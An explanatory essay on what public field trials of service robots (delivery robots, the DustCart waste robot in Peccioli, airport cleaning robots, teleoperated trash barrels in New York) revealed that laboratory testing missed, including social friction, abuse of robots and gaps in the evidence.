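# What public field trials of service robots in towns revealed that laboratory testing missed

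## What a field trial tests that a laboratory test does not

A service robot is a robot that does useful work for people outside industrial production, such as delivering meals, cleaning floors or assisting patients. *Responsible Service Robots* (van der Schoor, El Miri et al., 2025) cites industry figures showing that manufacturers sold more than 205,000 professional service robots in 2023, 30 percent more than the year before. Many of these machines work in warehouses and other closed premises, but since about 2010 towns and cities have also allowed them on sidewalks and in stations, hospitals and squares, where they meet people who did not choose to deal with a robot.

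A bystander is someone who shares the space with a robot but neither operates it nor ordered its service. Bystanders matter even when they never touch the robot. *Co-design Accessible Public Robots* (2024), a study with robot developers and people with mobility disabilities, cites earlier research in which even a passing encounter changed how people behaved.

A laboratory test takes place in a setting the developer controls, including a simulation or a closed test course. A field trial deploys the robot where it is meant to be used, among people and conditions the developer does not control. Control distinguishes the two, so a test in a real corridor with a colleague standing on a marked spot is still mostly a laboratory test.

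### The robots and their operators

Delivery robots are the most numerous kind on public streets. According to Wevolver, a site that publishes engineering specifications, the model from Starship Technologies, the largest operator, is about 70 centimeters long and 57 wide, weighs 35 kilograms, carries up to 10 kilograms and has a top speed of 6 kilometers per hour. It has twelve cameras, radar, ultrasonic sensors and time-of-flight cameras, which measure distance by timing reflected light. The newest robots from Serve Robotics, an American company, are faster, with a top speed of 11 miles per hour (18 kilometers per hour), according to its annual report for 2025 (*Form 10-K*). They also use lidar, a laser-based distance sensor. Serve had over 2,000 robots on sidewalks at the end of that year.

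Cleaning robots have no standard build. The Kelo AD, a disinfection robot, has a base that can roll in any direction, six ultraviolet lamps, and a ring of cameras that must detect people so that the lamps switch off near them. *Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces* (Bu, Bremers and colleagues, 2024) describes two much simpler robots made from trash barrels. The researchers bolted each barrel to a dolly, drove it with motors from old hoverboards and sent it around plazas in New York.

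Care is the loosest category. It includes robots that keep older people company, monitor their health or help with daily activities, as well as hospital delivery robots such as Moxi, which Serve acquired in January 2026. Moxi carries medicines and laboratory samples along hallways, rides elevators and enters patient areas, using onboard sensors to steer around people and equipment.

Companies call most of these machines autonomous, but many have a remote operator, a person who watches a robot from elsewhere and can steer it or make decisions for it. Serve's supervisors follow the fleet over live video and help at intersections or when a robot cannot find a way through, and one supervisor can oversee several deliveries at once. R&D World, a trade magazine, describes more human involvement in the robots that Coco Robotics ran for the delivery platform DoorDash, with onboard software handling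 basic navigation and human pilots doing the complex maneuvers. Starship's statements about supervision have changed. Starship Technologies' *Are Starship robots safe for pedestrians?*, an undated page from when the company had made some 4 million deliveries, describes the robots as "constantly monitored by a remote assistant". In April 2026, the company's *Autonomous Delivery Moves Into the Mainstream* (2026) described them as operating "without active human supervision". Both statements may have been true at the time.

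The New York barrels had no autonomy. Two hidden researchers steered them with gamepads, while people in the plaza assumed the barrels were driving themselves. Such a trial tests the operator and the radio link as well as the machine. Early in their testing, Bu and colleagues noticed that a barrel kept carrying out its previous command if it rolled out of range just before a stop command. They fixed this with a watchdog timer on the motor controller, which cuts the motors after one second without a signal.

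### From simulation to commercial service

Developers usually begin in software. Coco Robotics (2026) generates artificial streets, pedestrians, vehicles and obstacles to train its driving program before a robot leaves the warehouse. The developers can repeat a rare and dangerous scene as often as they like without hurting anyone. They also decide everything in it, including the surface, the light, the weather and what the pedestrians can do.

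Testing a physical robot in a laboratory or on a closed course adds real friction and sensor noise, but the developer still chooses the floor and the people. *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026), a study of how people react to robot errors, calls laboratory studies "cleaner" for this reason and faults them for leaving out the unpredictable world where the robots will work.

Outsiders can rarely see how much laboratory tests hold fixed. *Testing Service Robots in the Field*, by Ortega, Hochgeschwender and Berger, is an exception. It describes ten months of tests on the Kelo AD between June 2020 and April 2021. Two or three times a week, the developers ran exploratory sessions in which one of them tried to break the robot. Once a feature was stable, they ran endurance tests full-time for a week, following a written plan. For the safety-critical task of detecting people, the plan varied the person's distance,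 angle and posture, and whether a desk or wall hid part of the body. Almost all of these detection tests used the same room, only natural light, and a single person who mostly kept still.

The engineers had good reason to be selective, because every added condition multiplies the number of combinations. They sorted conditions into classes they expected the robot to handle alike, tested examples from each, and concentrated on the distances at which they doubted the sensors. But these classes could not include conditions that nobody had thought of. A plan written for one person, for example, would not have included two people walking close together, one hiding the other. The team held exploratory sessions partly to catch such omissions, and ended up running more variations than it had written down. Ortega and colleagues call all of this field testing because it used real surroundings from early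 on, but the scripted detection tests were closer to laboratory tests, since the engineers decided who stood where.

The next step is a supervised pilot, in which a few robots run on real streets with staff close by. San Francisco set legal limits on such pilots in December 2017. San Francisco Public Works' *Autonomous Delivery Devices on Sidewalks*, the text of the ordinance, allowed three robots per company and nine in the whole city. Permits lasted 180 days and could be extended up to twice, by 90 days each time. The robots could travel no faster than 3 miles per hour, and a human operator had to stay within 30 feet. Companies could test them only in districts zoned for production and repair, away from the streets with the worst injury records.

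These rules protected the public but limited what anyone could learn from the trials. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so a robot at Serve's present top speed carries about thirteen times the energy it would have at San Francisco's limit, and a good record at the lower speed is weak evidence of safety at the higher one. A nearby handler can also free a stuck robot before it blocks anyone, and passers-by may behave differently once they see that somebody is in charge. Bu and colleagues kept their interviewer away from the barrels because they were concerned about this effect on passers-by.

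Robots in commercial service operate without a handler and largely without a trial's time limit. In Japan, a revised traffic law opened public roads from April 2023 to delivery robots that met requirements such as size, according to METI, the economy and industry ministry. Operators still choose the conditions, however. Serve designs its robots for a defined range of road types, speeds and weather. Jones (2026) reports in *Coco's new delivery robot is hitting the streets, literally* that Coco's robots spend roughly a week mapping a new city's sidewalks, ramps and obstacles before launch. They also favor routes with good infrastructure and little traffic. A year without problems in carefully chosen neighborhoods therefore does not show how the robots would perform in others.

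Outsiders may overlook duration more easily than any other condition. The New York barrels spent 20 hours in the field over two summers. A fault that occurs on average once in a thousand hours has about a 2 percent chance of appearing in that time.

### Technical failures, incidents and social frictions

Field trials reveal three kinds of problems, and different people notice each. A technical failure is a breakdown in the robot or its equipment, which engineers find in their logs. An incident occurs when a robot injures someone, damages property or seriously obstructs people. Social friction is trouble between robots and people that can arise without a breakdown or an injury, as when pedestrians have to step around a robot, or when they fear, tease, kick or resent it.

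A small project in New York ran into both a technical and a social problem. Bu and colleagues had mounted the drive wheels at the exact center of the dolly so that the barrel could spin in place. On the plaza, the small caster wheels at the front and back rode up on little stones and lifted the drive wheels off the ground, and the barrel got stuck. Moving the drive wheels would have meant rearranging the electronics and drilling the metal again. The social problem arose when the team temporarily moved to a triangular traffic island with a subway entrance in the middle and pharmacies nearby. People there complained that the robots put others at risk. The researchers attribute this to the barrels breaking the island's unspoken rules about who walks where.

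The same event can be both a technical failure and an incident, as when a robot stalls across the only ramp a wheelchair user can take. Official definitions of an incident also differ. San Francisco required companies to report collisions, malfunctions, tampering, public complaints and breaches of the permit's operating rules as incidents, so a count of those reports would make a company look worse than a count of injuries would, for the same record. Near misses, in which a collision almost happens, need a separate measure. Researchers grade them by post-encroachment time, the number of seconds between one road user leaving a point and another reaching it.

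### Where the evidence comes from

Companies publish the most numbers, and they choose which ones. Serve claims a 99.8 percent completion rate, according to the trade publication The Robot Report. A completion rate counts every delivery that arrives, even if the robot crowds a pedestrian off the curb on the way. The rate at which remote operators have to step in would be more informative, and BTW Media's *Serve Robotics has to prove the delivery not the robot* calls it "the hidden labor line". Company figures can also be hard to reconcile with one another. Starship's older safety page gives more than 140,000 road crossings a day, while its April 2026 release, after 6 million further deliveries, gives 125,000, and neither page defines a crossing.

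Legal duties to disclose help somewhat. Serve is a listed company and must describe its risks to investors, and its annual report warns of possible safety incidents "arising from human supervision, connectivity issues, third-party software, or automation". *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares company filings with AI incidents, notes that a filing can disclose a type of risk without adequately describing the event. For automated cars, the American road-safety regulator, NHTSA, does collect crash reports from companies, but its *SGO 2021 01 Data Element Definitions* cautions that these may be incomplete or unverified and that access to crash data may affect reporting. Reports on sidewalk robots call for the same caution, because a company whose machines record every bump can look worse than one whose machines record few.

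When a city keeps records of a trial, someone outside the company sees the information, though the company often still supplies it. San Francisco required permit holders to send the city their test data and incidents every month and to let officials watch at least one session. Each robot also carried a label with the company's contact details, so a resident's complaint might well go first to the company, which then had to pass it on.

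Researchers who film in the street see things that nobody reports. *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025) studied how passers-by deal with a robot's uncertainty about what to do. A camera about 5 meters from the robot recorded 29 people stepping in to help over 15.5 hours. But a camera covers one spot for a limited time, and the robot is often the researchers' own. *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026) notes that little field research has been done on busy sidewalks, and that researchers don't control the commercial robots now appearing there.

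Interviews explain behavior that a camera only records. *Peek into the 'White-Box'* reports interviews of three to seven minutes each with 24 people who had engaged with the robot and 21 who had looked at it and left. Including the second group was wise because, as Bu and colleagues warn, people who dislike a robot may quietly avoid it, and interviews that overlook them will make the public seem friendlier than it is. Neither a camera nor an interviewer can reach someone who has switched to another street.

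Press reports cover more, but they favor dramatic events. Most research on this bias concerns general databases of AI incidents, which draw heavily on news coverage. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) cautions that such data typically reflect what gets reported more than what happens. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains that someone has to recognize the harm as a failure of the system, the account has to reach someone who will report it, and the biases at successive stages multiply. If half of all events passed each of four stages, one in sixteen would reach the public record. The events most likely to reach it are sudden and novel, with an articulate English-speaking victim. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), on AI incidents involving children, adds that harms that build up slowly rarely produce an event to report. By the same logic,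 the news will cover a filmed collision with a delivery robot but not an elderly resident who gives up her usual walk.

Court filings can contain dates, details of injuries and internal documents that appear nowhere else. But they exist only where an injured person found a lawyer and thought the claim worth pursuing, and a complaint gives only one side's version of events.

Liang, Babel and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Checklist for Deploying Robots in Public* that academic publishing gives researchers little reason to write up failures, so research groups repeat one another's mistakes.

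### Judging whether a laboratory could have known

Three questions apply to each deployment: what happened, how it became known, and whether a laboratory test could have shown it. There is usually good evidence for the first two. The third is easy to get wrong, because a fault that surfaced in the field was not necessarily missed in the laboratory. The company may have seen it in testing and launched anyway, or never run the relevant test. Outsiders can seldom tell, since companies rarely publish their test records, and those records may be incomplete. Kelo's engineers kept more records than most, yet Ortega and colleagues had to set aside 238 log files that they could not link to a test report.

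An outsider can judge whether a feasible test would have exposed a problem. A handful of gravel on the laboratory floor would have exposed the problem with the New York barrels' wheels. No feasible laboratory test would have exposed the complaints on the traffic island, because they depended on the habits of people crossing there. Liang and colleagues report a case in between. In 2025 one of them ran a robot in a university rotunda that was more crowded than expected. The robot had to move more than planned, and after several hours a motor overheated. A bench test at that load would have shown the weakness, but the team didn't know what the load would be until the crowd arrived.

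## A waste-collecting robot in Peccioli, Italy, in 2010

Peccioli is a medieval hill town in Tuscany with about 5,000 inhabitants, a quarter of them over 65. From June 15 to August 7, 2010, some residents could phone for a robot called DustCart to take away their household waste. DustCart was a bin on wheels about the size of a person. It was developed in DustBot, a research project that received almost €2 million from the European Union, according to *Robots designed to clean up our streets*, a page on CORDIS, the EU's research information service.

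Paolo Dario of the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna, a university in Pisa, led the project. His team had already demonstrated DustCart to the public in several countries, but Peccioli was meant to be a real service. *Europe's first mobile robotic bin-on-call* (2010), a press report published midway through the trial, notes that households in such pilots did not get their normal waste collection. Salvini, Teti and colleagues (2011), who took part in the trial, knew of no earlier service robot that had worked in a town for so long.

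### How a collection worked

A user dialed a toll-free number, and software at a control station answered, assigned a robot and texted the user its arrival time. When the robot reached the collection point, the user pressed a button on its touchscreen to open the bin and chose an icon for paper, plastic or unsorted waste, while voice messages explained the steps. DustCart then drove the bag to a discharge area. The service ran from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m. every day except Tuesday, when a street market kept the robots off the road until 3 p.m.

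The engineers stopped using GPS and a compass for Peccioli, according to Dario's slides about the project, *Autonomous Systems and Robot Companions* (2012). They may have done so because old buildings along narrow streets tend to block satellite signals. The robot instead estimated its position by odometry, adding up the turns of its wheels. Every small wheel slip adds to the error, so the robot corrected its estimate using optical beacons along the route. Ferri, Manzi and colleagues (2011), in *DustCart, an autonomous robot for door-to-door garbage collection*, report that the remaining errors were small enough for safe navigation. The engineers also gave DustCart a new four-wheeled base for stability on slopes, batteries that lasted up to ten hours, and new software for planning paths and avoiding obstacles.

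DustCart avoided obstacles by itself, and software at the control station sent it commands over a wireless link. Remote operators watched through cameras in the streets and on the robot. Dario told the press that they intervened only in an emergency or when the technology failed. His slides give the number of collections and the kilograms of waste but not the number of interventions, so an outsider cannot check how close the robot came to working "in complete autonomy", as Salvini and colleagues describe it.

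The organizers adapted the streets as well. The route ran for about 300 meters along three nearly flat streets and part of a square in the busiest part of town, with shops and bars on both sides. Cars still used these streets. A yellow lane on the left side of the road marked where the robots would travel, in the same direction as the cars, and road signs warned drivers about it. DustCart could not give way to a car, so the organizers planned three stopping places in each street to keep traffic from backing up behind it.

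### What the trial found

Accounts differ on how many people used the service. Salvini and colleagues give 35 users, Dario counts 24 families and 10 businesses, and the press report gives around 100 households. The press figure probably includes everyone who could have taken part, since the test area contained 110 families and businesses. The organizers accepted the first of these who asked to join, up to the number they thought the system could handle.

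The totals also differ slightly. The 2011 article gives 382 collections, 114.6 kilometers and 560 kilograms of waste. Dario's slides give 402 collections, 120.6 kilometers and 584 kilograms for the same 47 days and 454 hours of service. In both versions the distance is exactly 300 meters times the number of collections, so it looks as if somebody calculated it from the length of the route rather than measuring it. The weight comes to little more than a third of a kilogram per user per day, which suggests that users disposed of much of their waste some other way.

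No accidents occurred in some 400 collections, but at an average of 18 minutes each, the robots spent only about 120 hours collecting. A statistical rule of thumb is that if an event has not happened in *n* independent trials, one can be 95 percent confident that its true rate is below 3/*n*. For 400 collections, that limit is about one accident in 130. A service making 1,000 collections a day could therefore have seven accidents daily and still be consistent with the Peccioli record.

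Nearly all the users surveyed were satisfied (20 of 21, judging by the percentages in Dario's slides), and the average score was 8.57 out of 10. The shortcoming they mentioned most was apparently traffic, with six mentions, followed by the bin's low capacity with three and slow service with two. Users waited 18 minutes on average after calling, and the robot then took another 18 minutes to complete a circuit that a pedestrian could walk in about four, although loading and unloading account for some of that time.

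The 2011 article is inconsistent about traffic. Its opening describes the robot as sharing the streets with pedestrians, bicycles and cars "without causing any problems". Near the end, Salvini and colleagues name congestion as one of the trial's main problems and conclude that Peccioli's streets are too small for both robots and cars, even with a robot lane. The later statement deserves more weight because it is specific, counts against the researchers' own project and agrees with the users' answers. Serious obstruction is an incident even when nobody is hurt, so the trial could have had incidents even though it had no accidents.

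All three shortcomings could have been found without a town trial. Timing the robot on a closed course would have shown how slow it was, and inspecting the bin would have shown how little it held. The engineers already knew that DustCart could not give way and had planned for it, but in the field they learned that their remedy fell short. They would probably have learned the same by having a few colleagues drive cars along a mock street of the right width. The organizers did need real users to find out whether people would tolerate an 18-minute wait for a small bin.

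### A robot without a place in traffic law

The organizers emphasized law and public acceptance more than engineering. DustCart used a public road, but traffic law had no category for it. It was not a pedestrian, and it was not an ordinary vehicle because it had no driver, which Article 8 of the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires of every moving vehicle. The lane and the signs made the trial possible, but Salvini and colleagues stress that these arrangements were valid only for a temporary test. A permanent service would have needed a change in the law like the one Japan made for delivery robots in 2023.

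Because DustCart had no driver, it also fell outside Italy's compulsory motor insurance. The university's insurer agreed to extend an existing research policy to the trial for an additional premium of about €800 to €850. The policy covered harm to others but not damage to the robots, which the organizers' broker said was harder to insure.

Dario treated the insurance as evidence of safety, telling the press that it "basically means that the insurer is satisfied that the robot is safe". That is doubtful, since an insurer without accident data can only guess at a price. Dario later co-wrote a more skeptical paper, *On Robots and Insurance* (Bertolini, Salvini and colleagues, 2016), which concedes that the premium did not reflect a precise calculation of the risks from existing data. The paper describes such a contract as potentially hazardous for both sides and unsuitable for a robot on general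 sale.

### Winning over the town

The municipality had worked with the university since 1995, so its residents were used to researchers. Before the trial, it held two public meetings, one to explain the project and what it might mean for Peccioli, and another to teach people how to call and use the robot. The organizers also ran a press campaign, and the wider program included lessons for schoolchildren and their teachers. Earlier, the designers had asked potential users what mattered to them in a robot like this. They rated "does not hurt me" and "easy to use" highest, and quietness among the lowest.

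Some residents still had doubts. According to Salvini and colleagues, they were convinced when reminded of Oscar, a garbage collector who used to come with his truck when people called him. DustCart could seem like a return to an old custom. The researchers also credit people's trust in their local government, and admit that these factors are not enough to predict whether such a robot would succeed in future.

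The cameras filmed everyone on the street, including people who had never asked for the service. The organizers put up signs warning of the cameras, as Italy's data protection code required, but bystanders who did not want to be filmed could do little except avoid the busiest streets in town.

### Teasing and abuse

Before the Peccioli trial, members of the DustBot team had seen people mistreat robots. *How safe are service robots in urban environments?* (Salvini, Ciaravella and colleagues, 2010) describes how the public behaved around robots at a demonstration in South Korea. The paper is easily mistaken for a report on Peccioli because it came out in September 2010, a month after that trial. Dario's slides list only one demonstration in South Korea, from October 19 to 25, 2009, almost eight months before DustCart began work in Tuscany.

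The most interesting result was that young people were extremely curious about the robots and quite often treated them aggressively. The paper uses "bullying" to mean improper and violent behavior intended to damage a robot or impede its work. It recommends that designers address bullying early, because abuse could make robots less safe and limit their use. The results were preliminary, and the definition is hard to apply from a distance because it depends on intent. A teenager who steps in front of a robot may want to obstruct it or may only want to see whether it stops, and both look the same to an observer.

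Researchers in Japan later tested a robot in a shopping mall that politely asked people to step aside. Many children refused and blocked its way on purpose, according to Engadget's *Researchers program robot to run from kid bullies* (2015). Some also insulted it, and one child called it an idiot eight times. When the researchers interviewed the children, half of them thought their behavior was stressful or painful for the robot, according to Business Insider's *Japanese researchers watch as a gang of children beats up their robot*.

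The researchers built a computer simulation from their observations. IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System* explains that, in the simulation, abuse happened mostly when children were in groups and no adults were near. The researchers then programmed the robot to estimate the probability of abuse whenever people approached. The estimate rose for anyone shorter than 4 feet 6 inches (137 centimeters) without an adult, and rose further for a group. If it was high, the robot changed direction or headed for taller people. This only helps where adults would intervene, and some adults attack robots themselves. A man wrecked the hitchhiking robot hitchBOT in 2015, and people have tipped over delivery robots in Chicago.

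Abuse may also spread from one person to the next. Robotics & Automation News (2025) reports on research led by Taeshik Gong at Hanyang University in South Korea, which found that some people who see someone abuse a service robot copy the aggressor, while others feel empathy for the robot and behave more kindly. Their reaction depends largely on how humanlike the robot looks and on their own moral identity. If people react the same way on the street, a few early incidents could influence how a whole neighborhood treats a robot, and a short trial might miss this.

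A laboratory can test part of this by having colleagues surround a robot and recording whether it stops, calls an operator or pushes on. Any robot that reliably stops for people will be easy to block. But such a test cannot show how often strangers will block a robot, or what else they will think of doing. The Japanese simulation was useful because the researchers had first watched real children.

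### A trial run by the robot's makers

The people who built DustCart also ran the trial and reported on it. RoboTech, a spin-off company of the university, carried out the test, according to ECHORD's company profile *Robotech Srl*, and one of its employees co-wrote the 2011 article. During the trial, Dario told the press that the team could raise several million euros from investors if the trial went well, and he estimated a European market of at least 100,000 robots. The people with the most to gain therefore chose the route, the users and the questions, though this is no reason to think that they hid accidents.

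Salvini and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions were partially controlled and that the trial was too short to bring out further ethical, legal and social problems. They give abuse as an example, since the trial could not show whether people would vandalize the robot or simply gather round it and block its way. They would also have liked to know what garbage collectors and other road users would think of a permanent robot. The questionnaire went to users, who had volunteered for the service, and not to the drivers stuck behind DustCart, who were the people most likely to object to it. The trial lasted less than eight weeks, while Dario's plan for bringing the project's robot to market called for more than three months of testing with real users.

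The Peccioli trial took place under favourable conditions, so it is better evidence of problems than of their absence. Congestion arose despite a marked lane, warning signs, planned stops and help from the municipal police, so a town that offered less support could expect worse. The lack of reported abuse is much weaker evidence of how people elsewhere would treat a robot, because Peccioli's residents had heard about it at meetings and in the press, the streets had cameras, and the town hall backed the project. At the demonstration in South Korea, young people began abusing the robots within a week.

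## Cleaning robots in a railway station and an airport

The floor-cleaning robots in stations and airports are ordinary commercial products, unlike DustCart, a prototype whose own developers ran its trial. Researchers who did not build the cleaning robots have filmed how travelers react to them. The robots generally stop or steer around whatever is in their way reliably, but they still cause trouble.

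### A cleaning robot in a German station

*Findings From A Qualitative Field Study with An Autonomous Robot in Public* (Babel, Kraus and Baumann, 2022) describes how passers-by reacted to a large commercial cleaning robot in a German railway station. Video showed that most people noticed the robot. About a third ignored it, and one in four changed their pace or path to avoid it.

If 1,000 people passed such a robot in a day, about 250 would adjust their walk for it, and probably none would report it. People also step around one another and around a cleaner with a mop, so these adjustments do not make the robot a nuisance. Judging the figure fairly would require knowing how many people make way for a human driving the same kind of machine.

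A conflict arises when somebody stands where the robot needs to clean. The robot can wait for the person to step aside. *Development and Testing of Psychological Conflict Resolution Strategies for Assertive Robots*, an earlier study by the same researchers, tested whether strategies that work for human negotiators would get people to step aside more often than waiting would. The researchers expected the strategies to do so, but they also expected people to accept and trust the robot less if it used negative ones. A robot that waits without giving any signal leaves people to guess what it will do next, even though waiting looks polite.

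In *Human Interactions with Autonomous Mobile Robots in Public Spaces*, a survey of 46 studies, Karakaya, Camara and Perinpanayagam (2025) describe an indoor cleaning robot that people sometimes obstructed, bullied and vandalized. They suggest fear, frustration, misunderstanding and curiosity as possible motives. Another study in the survey, of an outdoor delivery robot, reported no bullying. Two studies are too few to explain the difference, and the survey offers few others for comparison because only about 15 percent of the 46 were observational.

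### Six hours of video from an airport

In *Walking with Robots*, Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026) examined a small number of encounters almost second by second. They followed two robots, the chest-high Nilfisk Liberty SC60 and the hip-high Ecobot 40, on normal daytime shifts at a major European airport. They collected six hours of video in three public areas. Some of it shows staff driving the machines to and from storage, so the footage contains less than six hours of the robots cleaning by themselves.

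From this footage the team picked 40 clips, each between ten seconds and three minutes long. They looked for moments when something went wrong and for encounters that were typical or unusually smooth. They then transcribed 22 shorter clips movement by movement, a method borrowed from the study of conversation, in which the timing of one person's action shapes what the next person does. Because the researchers chose clips for what they illustrated, the clips can't be used to calculate how often the robots caused trouble, but they are much better evidence of how the trouble starts.

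The researchers were visible throughout. Two carried cameras, often close to the robot, and a cleaner with a staff badge accompanied them. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that this may have drawn extra attention to the robots. Because the robots brake for obstacles, people walking close to them may also have caused some of their stops.

One clip shows how quickly a suitable place for cleaning can become unsuitable. The Ecobot was sweeping around a closed gate without disturbing anyone when a plane arrived and passengers streamed out. The robot moved into the gate area and got stuck in the crowd behind a luggage trolley, until the cleaning supervisor drove it away. Brown and colleagues write in their main text that the robot blocked the passengers' way, which would count as an incident. In a caption to the same scene, however, they write that it did not block the way but that people had to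 walk around it, which would not count as one.

### The halting problem

In another clip, a couple and a mother with her child were crossing a hall toward a robot. The two pairs were close together but were not one group. If the robot had kept going, it would probably have been out of the way by the time they arrived. Instead it stopped in the middle of their path, and both pairs stopped too. After a few seconds, the pairs walked around the robot, one on each side. Almost immediately it started again, into the path the mother and child had just chosen. The mother pulled the child along, nearly at a run, to get past in time.

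Brown and colleagues call this the halting problem. A robot stops, people cannot tell whether it is yielding or stuck, and so they stop too. Brown and other co-authors had earlier described the same problem in self-driving cars, using videos from social media. Some of those cars appeared to wait for another driver and then moved off just as the other driver did.

The robot in the hall had probably braked because its sensors detected people ahead. It was not yielding to them. When the pedestrians walked around it, they cleared the space in front, which would have allowed it to start again just as they committed to a new path. If so, its braking caused the detour that it then drove into. Two pedestrians on a collision course usually avoid this by making small, early adjustments, each responding to the other's. The robot made no such adjustment and even turned slightly toward the mother and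 child.

Engineers could have staged this scene in a laboratory with four colleagues and an empty hall, but they would have had to count hesitating and hurrying as failures, because the robot would have passed a test that counted only collisions. Robotics researchers already knew of a related fault, in which a robot in a crowd freezes because it cannot predict a path that keeps it far enough from everyone. The manufacturers may therefore have known about the problem and judged it tolerable.

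### A queue at a café

A robot also needs to recognize which people belong together. A camera the researchers had mounted on the Nilfisk filmed its approach to three people queuing at an airport café. The robot headed for the small gap between the first person and the second. The man at the front stepped forward and the two women behind him moved back to let it through. The robot stopped and wiggled slightly from side to side while all three stared at it. After a second or two, the woman next to the gap widened it further. The robot's steering wheel, which staff use when they ride the machine, spun all the way right, then all the way left. The robot then turned and drove around the far side of the queue, where the third person had to get out of its way.

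All three people had moved to make room for the robot, but it did not use the space, which led only to the café counter. This was accommodation work, the things bystanders do to let a robot function.

People in a queue may be strangers, but their positions show who will be served next, so a gap between them is not free floor. A distance sensor cannot distinguish the two. Pedestrians recognise a queue at a glance and walk around it, as they do with families and groups of friends. Researchers have long worked on giving robots the same ability. Brown and colleagues cite, for example, *A Social Robot that Stands in Line*, a 2002 paper by Yasushi Nakauchi and Reid Simmons. To find a queue, software has to consider which way people are facing as well as how far apart they are.

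The engineers could have tested how the Nilfisk cleaning robot responds to a café queue by having three colleagues stand in line. They would only have had to think of it, and café queues are common in airports.

### Outside the toilets

The longest disruption took place at a toilet entrance, where eight people were waiting or on their way in. A robot was moving back and forth about a meter from the doors, near a man who was waiting for his companion with his luggage on the floor. When she came out, the robot began to clean right in front of them and then steered between them and their bags. They grabbed the bags and backed away. The robot got stuck again among the people coming and going, and eventually stopped directly in front of the toilet door.

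It was obvious to the travelers why people were standing there, because they could see the toilets and had waited outside toilets themselves. Brown and colleagues use the sociological term "scenic intelligibility" for this ability to understand a place from what people are doing in it, and to understand what people are doing from the place. The robot treated the area only as a floor to clean, parts of which were empty for a few seconds at a time. A robot with a simple navigation pattern can easily block a door because it follows the edge of the room.

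A robot may not need anything like human understanding to avoid this. Airport staff know where the toilets are and could exclude those areas during busy hours. They also know when planes land, which would have helped at the gate. The cleaners already preferred to run the robots at night, when the gates tended to be quieter. But schedules and maps would not help with a queue that forms in an unexpected place, or with a suitcase that someone has just put down.

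### Socially aware movement

Brown and colleagues propose a more ambitious goal, socially aware movement, in which robots move with an understanding of both the space and what is happening in it. They offer designers three ideas. First, a robot should treat movement as a sequence in which each party's move responds to the last, so a robot waiting for an elevator should stand where people can see that it is waiting. Second, it should recognize groups and roles, and distinguish someone in a queue from someone standing idly with a lot of luggage. Third, it should take account of what a place is for, including how that changes during the day.

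The authors leave the engineering to others and concede that isolating parts of human social understanding that a computer can handle is difficult. The three ideas would probably not be equally hard to build. A robot could wait until people had walked past before it started again, without knowing who they were. To recognize families and occupations, it would have to classify strangers by appearance, which is more prone to error and would give bystanders a new reason to object to its cameras.

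According to Brown and colleagues, most earlier research on how robots should move among people took place in simulations and laboratory experiments. But *Evaluation of Socially-Aware Robot Navigation*, a review of such research, describes one team that tested its navigation software in a crowded cafeteria, collecting 488 runs over three months. A trial that long would be more likely than a few hours of selected clips to show engineers whether a change to a robot's movement helped.

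### Trash barrels steered by people

People steered the trash-barrel robots in New York, so those trials give some idea of what might change if a robot could read a scene as a person does. *Making Sense of Robots in Public Spaces* (Bu, Fischer and Ju, 2025) analyzes two weeks of trials at Astor Place, a Manhattan plaza with café tables, in September and October 2022. The barrels, one for recycling and one for other trash, were out for up to two hours on weekday afternoons. Their hidden operators, who had practiced in the laboratory, sat at the edge of the seating area. They had instructions to avoid tables and passers-by, not to speed up toward anyone nearby, and to respond when people asked for something.

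The operators could also offer a barrel to someone who looked ready for it, such as a person taking the last bite of a burger. The airport robots lacked this kind of judgment. Even a wiggle could be useful. Bu and colleagues explain in their field notes that they programmed one gamepad button to make a barrel turn quickly left and right as a form of expression. The Nilfisk made a similar movement at the café and only confused people, but in New York a person chose when to do it.

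Popular Science's *Robot trash cans have survived a New York City field test* reported that most people who interacted with the robot trash barrels welcomed their help. Bu, Fischer and Ju studied 274 interactions and interviewed 65 individuals or groups, whose descriptions of the barrels ranged from "adorable" to "creepy" and "dystopian". One person found it "startling to see nobody with them" and then decided the barrels were a good idea.

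In interviews, people also had opinions about the idea of robotic trash cans and what it would mean for society, not just about how the barrels moved. They wanted to know more about the deployment because the answers would affect how they treated the robots. Better navigation cannot resolve these concerns. The complaints when the team moved to a traffic island support this, since human operators were steering the barrels there too.

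The plaza and the airport are only partly comparable. People sitting at tables are easier to approach than a crowd leaving a plane, and Brown and colleagues regard the airport as the harder setting because it changes so fast. The New York team had also chosen a robot that was unlikely to upset anyone. They first proposed robotic chairs, which might have been a hazard. The plaza's owner favored robotic barrels, which nobody had to touch and which would help the janitors without replacing them.

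The operators also hid some of the barrels' failures. When one barrel got stuck on uneven ground, the operator of the other used it to push the first free, so that people would keep believing both were autonomous. Visitors therefore judged robots that seemed more capable than they were. The field notes describe steering a barrel in a straight line through city streets as arduous, despite all the preparation in the laboratory.

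### Whether the airport robots were good enough

Brown and colleagues ask how good a robot in a public place has to be. The airport's robots were arguably already good enough. They mostly avoided collisions, and the delays they caused were short. The cleaning staff found that the robots saved time, and having them helped the airport look modern. People in public places are also used to walking around obstacles and waiting for one another, so a robot in the way is only a small disruption.

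Brown and colleagues reject this conclusion for two reasons. First, the small disruptions matter, because passengers' frustrations add up and cleaners have to look after the robots. Second, avoiding collisions is too low a standard, because a robot that stops for no visible reason becomes an obstacle itself.

Of the two drawbacks, the extra work for cleaners is better supported by the evidence. The researchers saw staff transport the machines, sweep under benches where the robots could not reach, clean some areas again and take over when a robot got too close to people. They also watched a call to a manufacturer about a malfunctioning robot. The robots may still have saved labor overall, but any estimate of how much must subtract this work.

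The effect on passengers is harder to establish. The researchers interviewed the head of the cleaning unit and two cleaners, but they inferred passengers' frustration from video, in which some of the people affected looked amused. Even trivial delays could add up to a considerable loss of time. If a robot held up 1,000 passengers a day for five seconds each, they would lose a total of about 83 minutes a day, none of which would appear in the cleaning budget.

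How much robots disrupt a public space depends on how many there are and who has to get around them. A mother can pull her child past a robot that starts unexpectedly, but a passenger on crutches may have to stand and wait. Ten robots in the same hall might also get in one another's way, which a trial with one robot at a time would not show.

The problem is also harder to notice when passengers work around it. If they move their bags and the robot finishes the floor, its operator sees a completed job. The airport and the manufacturer then have little reason to change anything unless somebody complains or happens to be filming.

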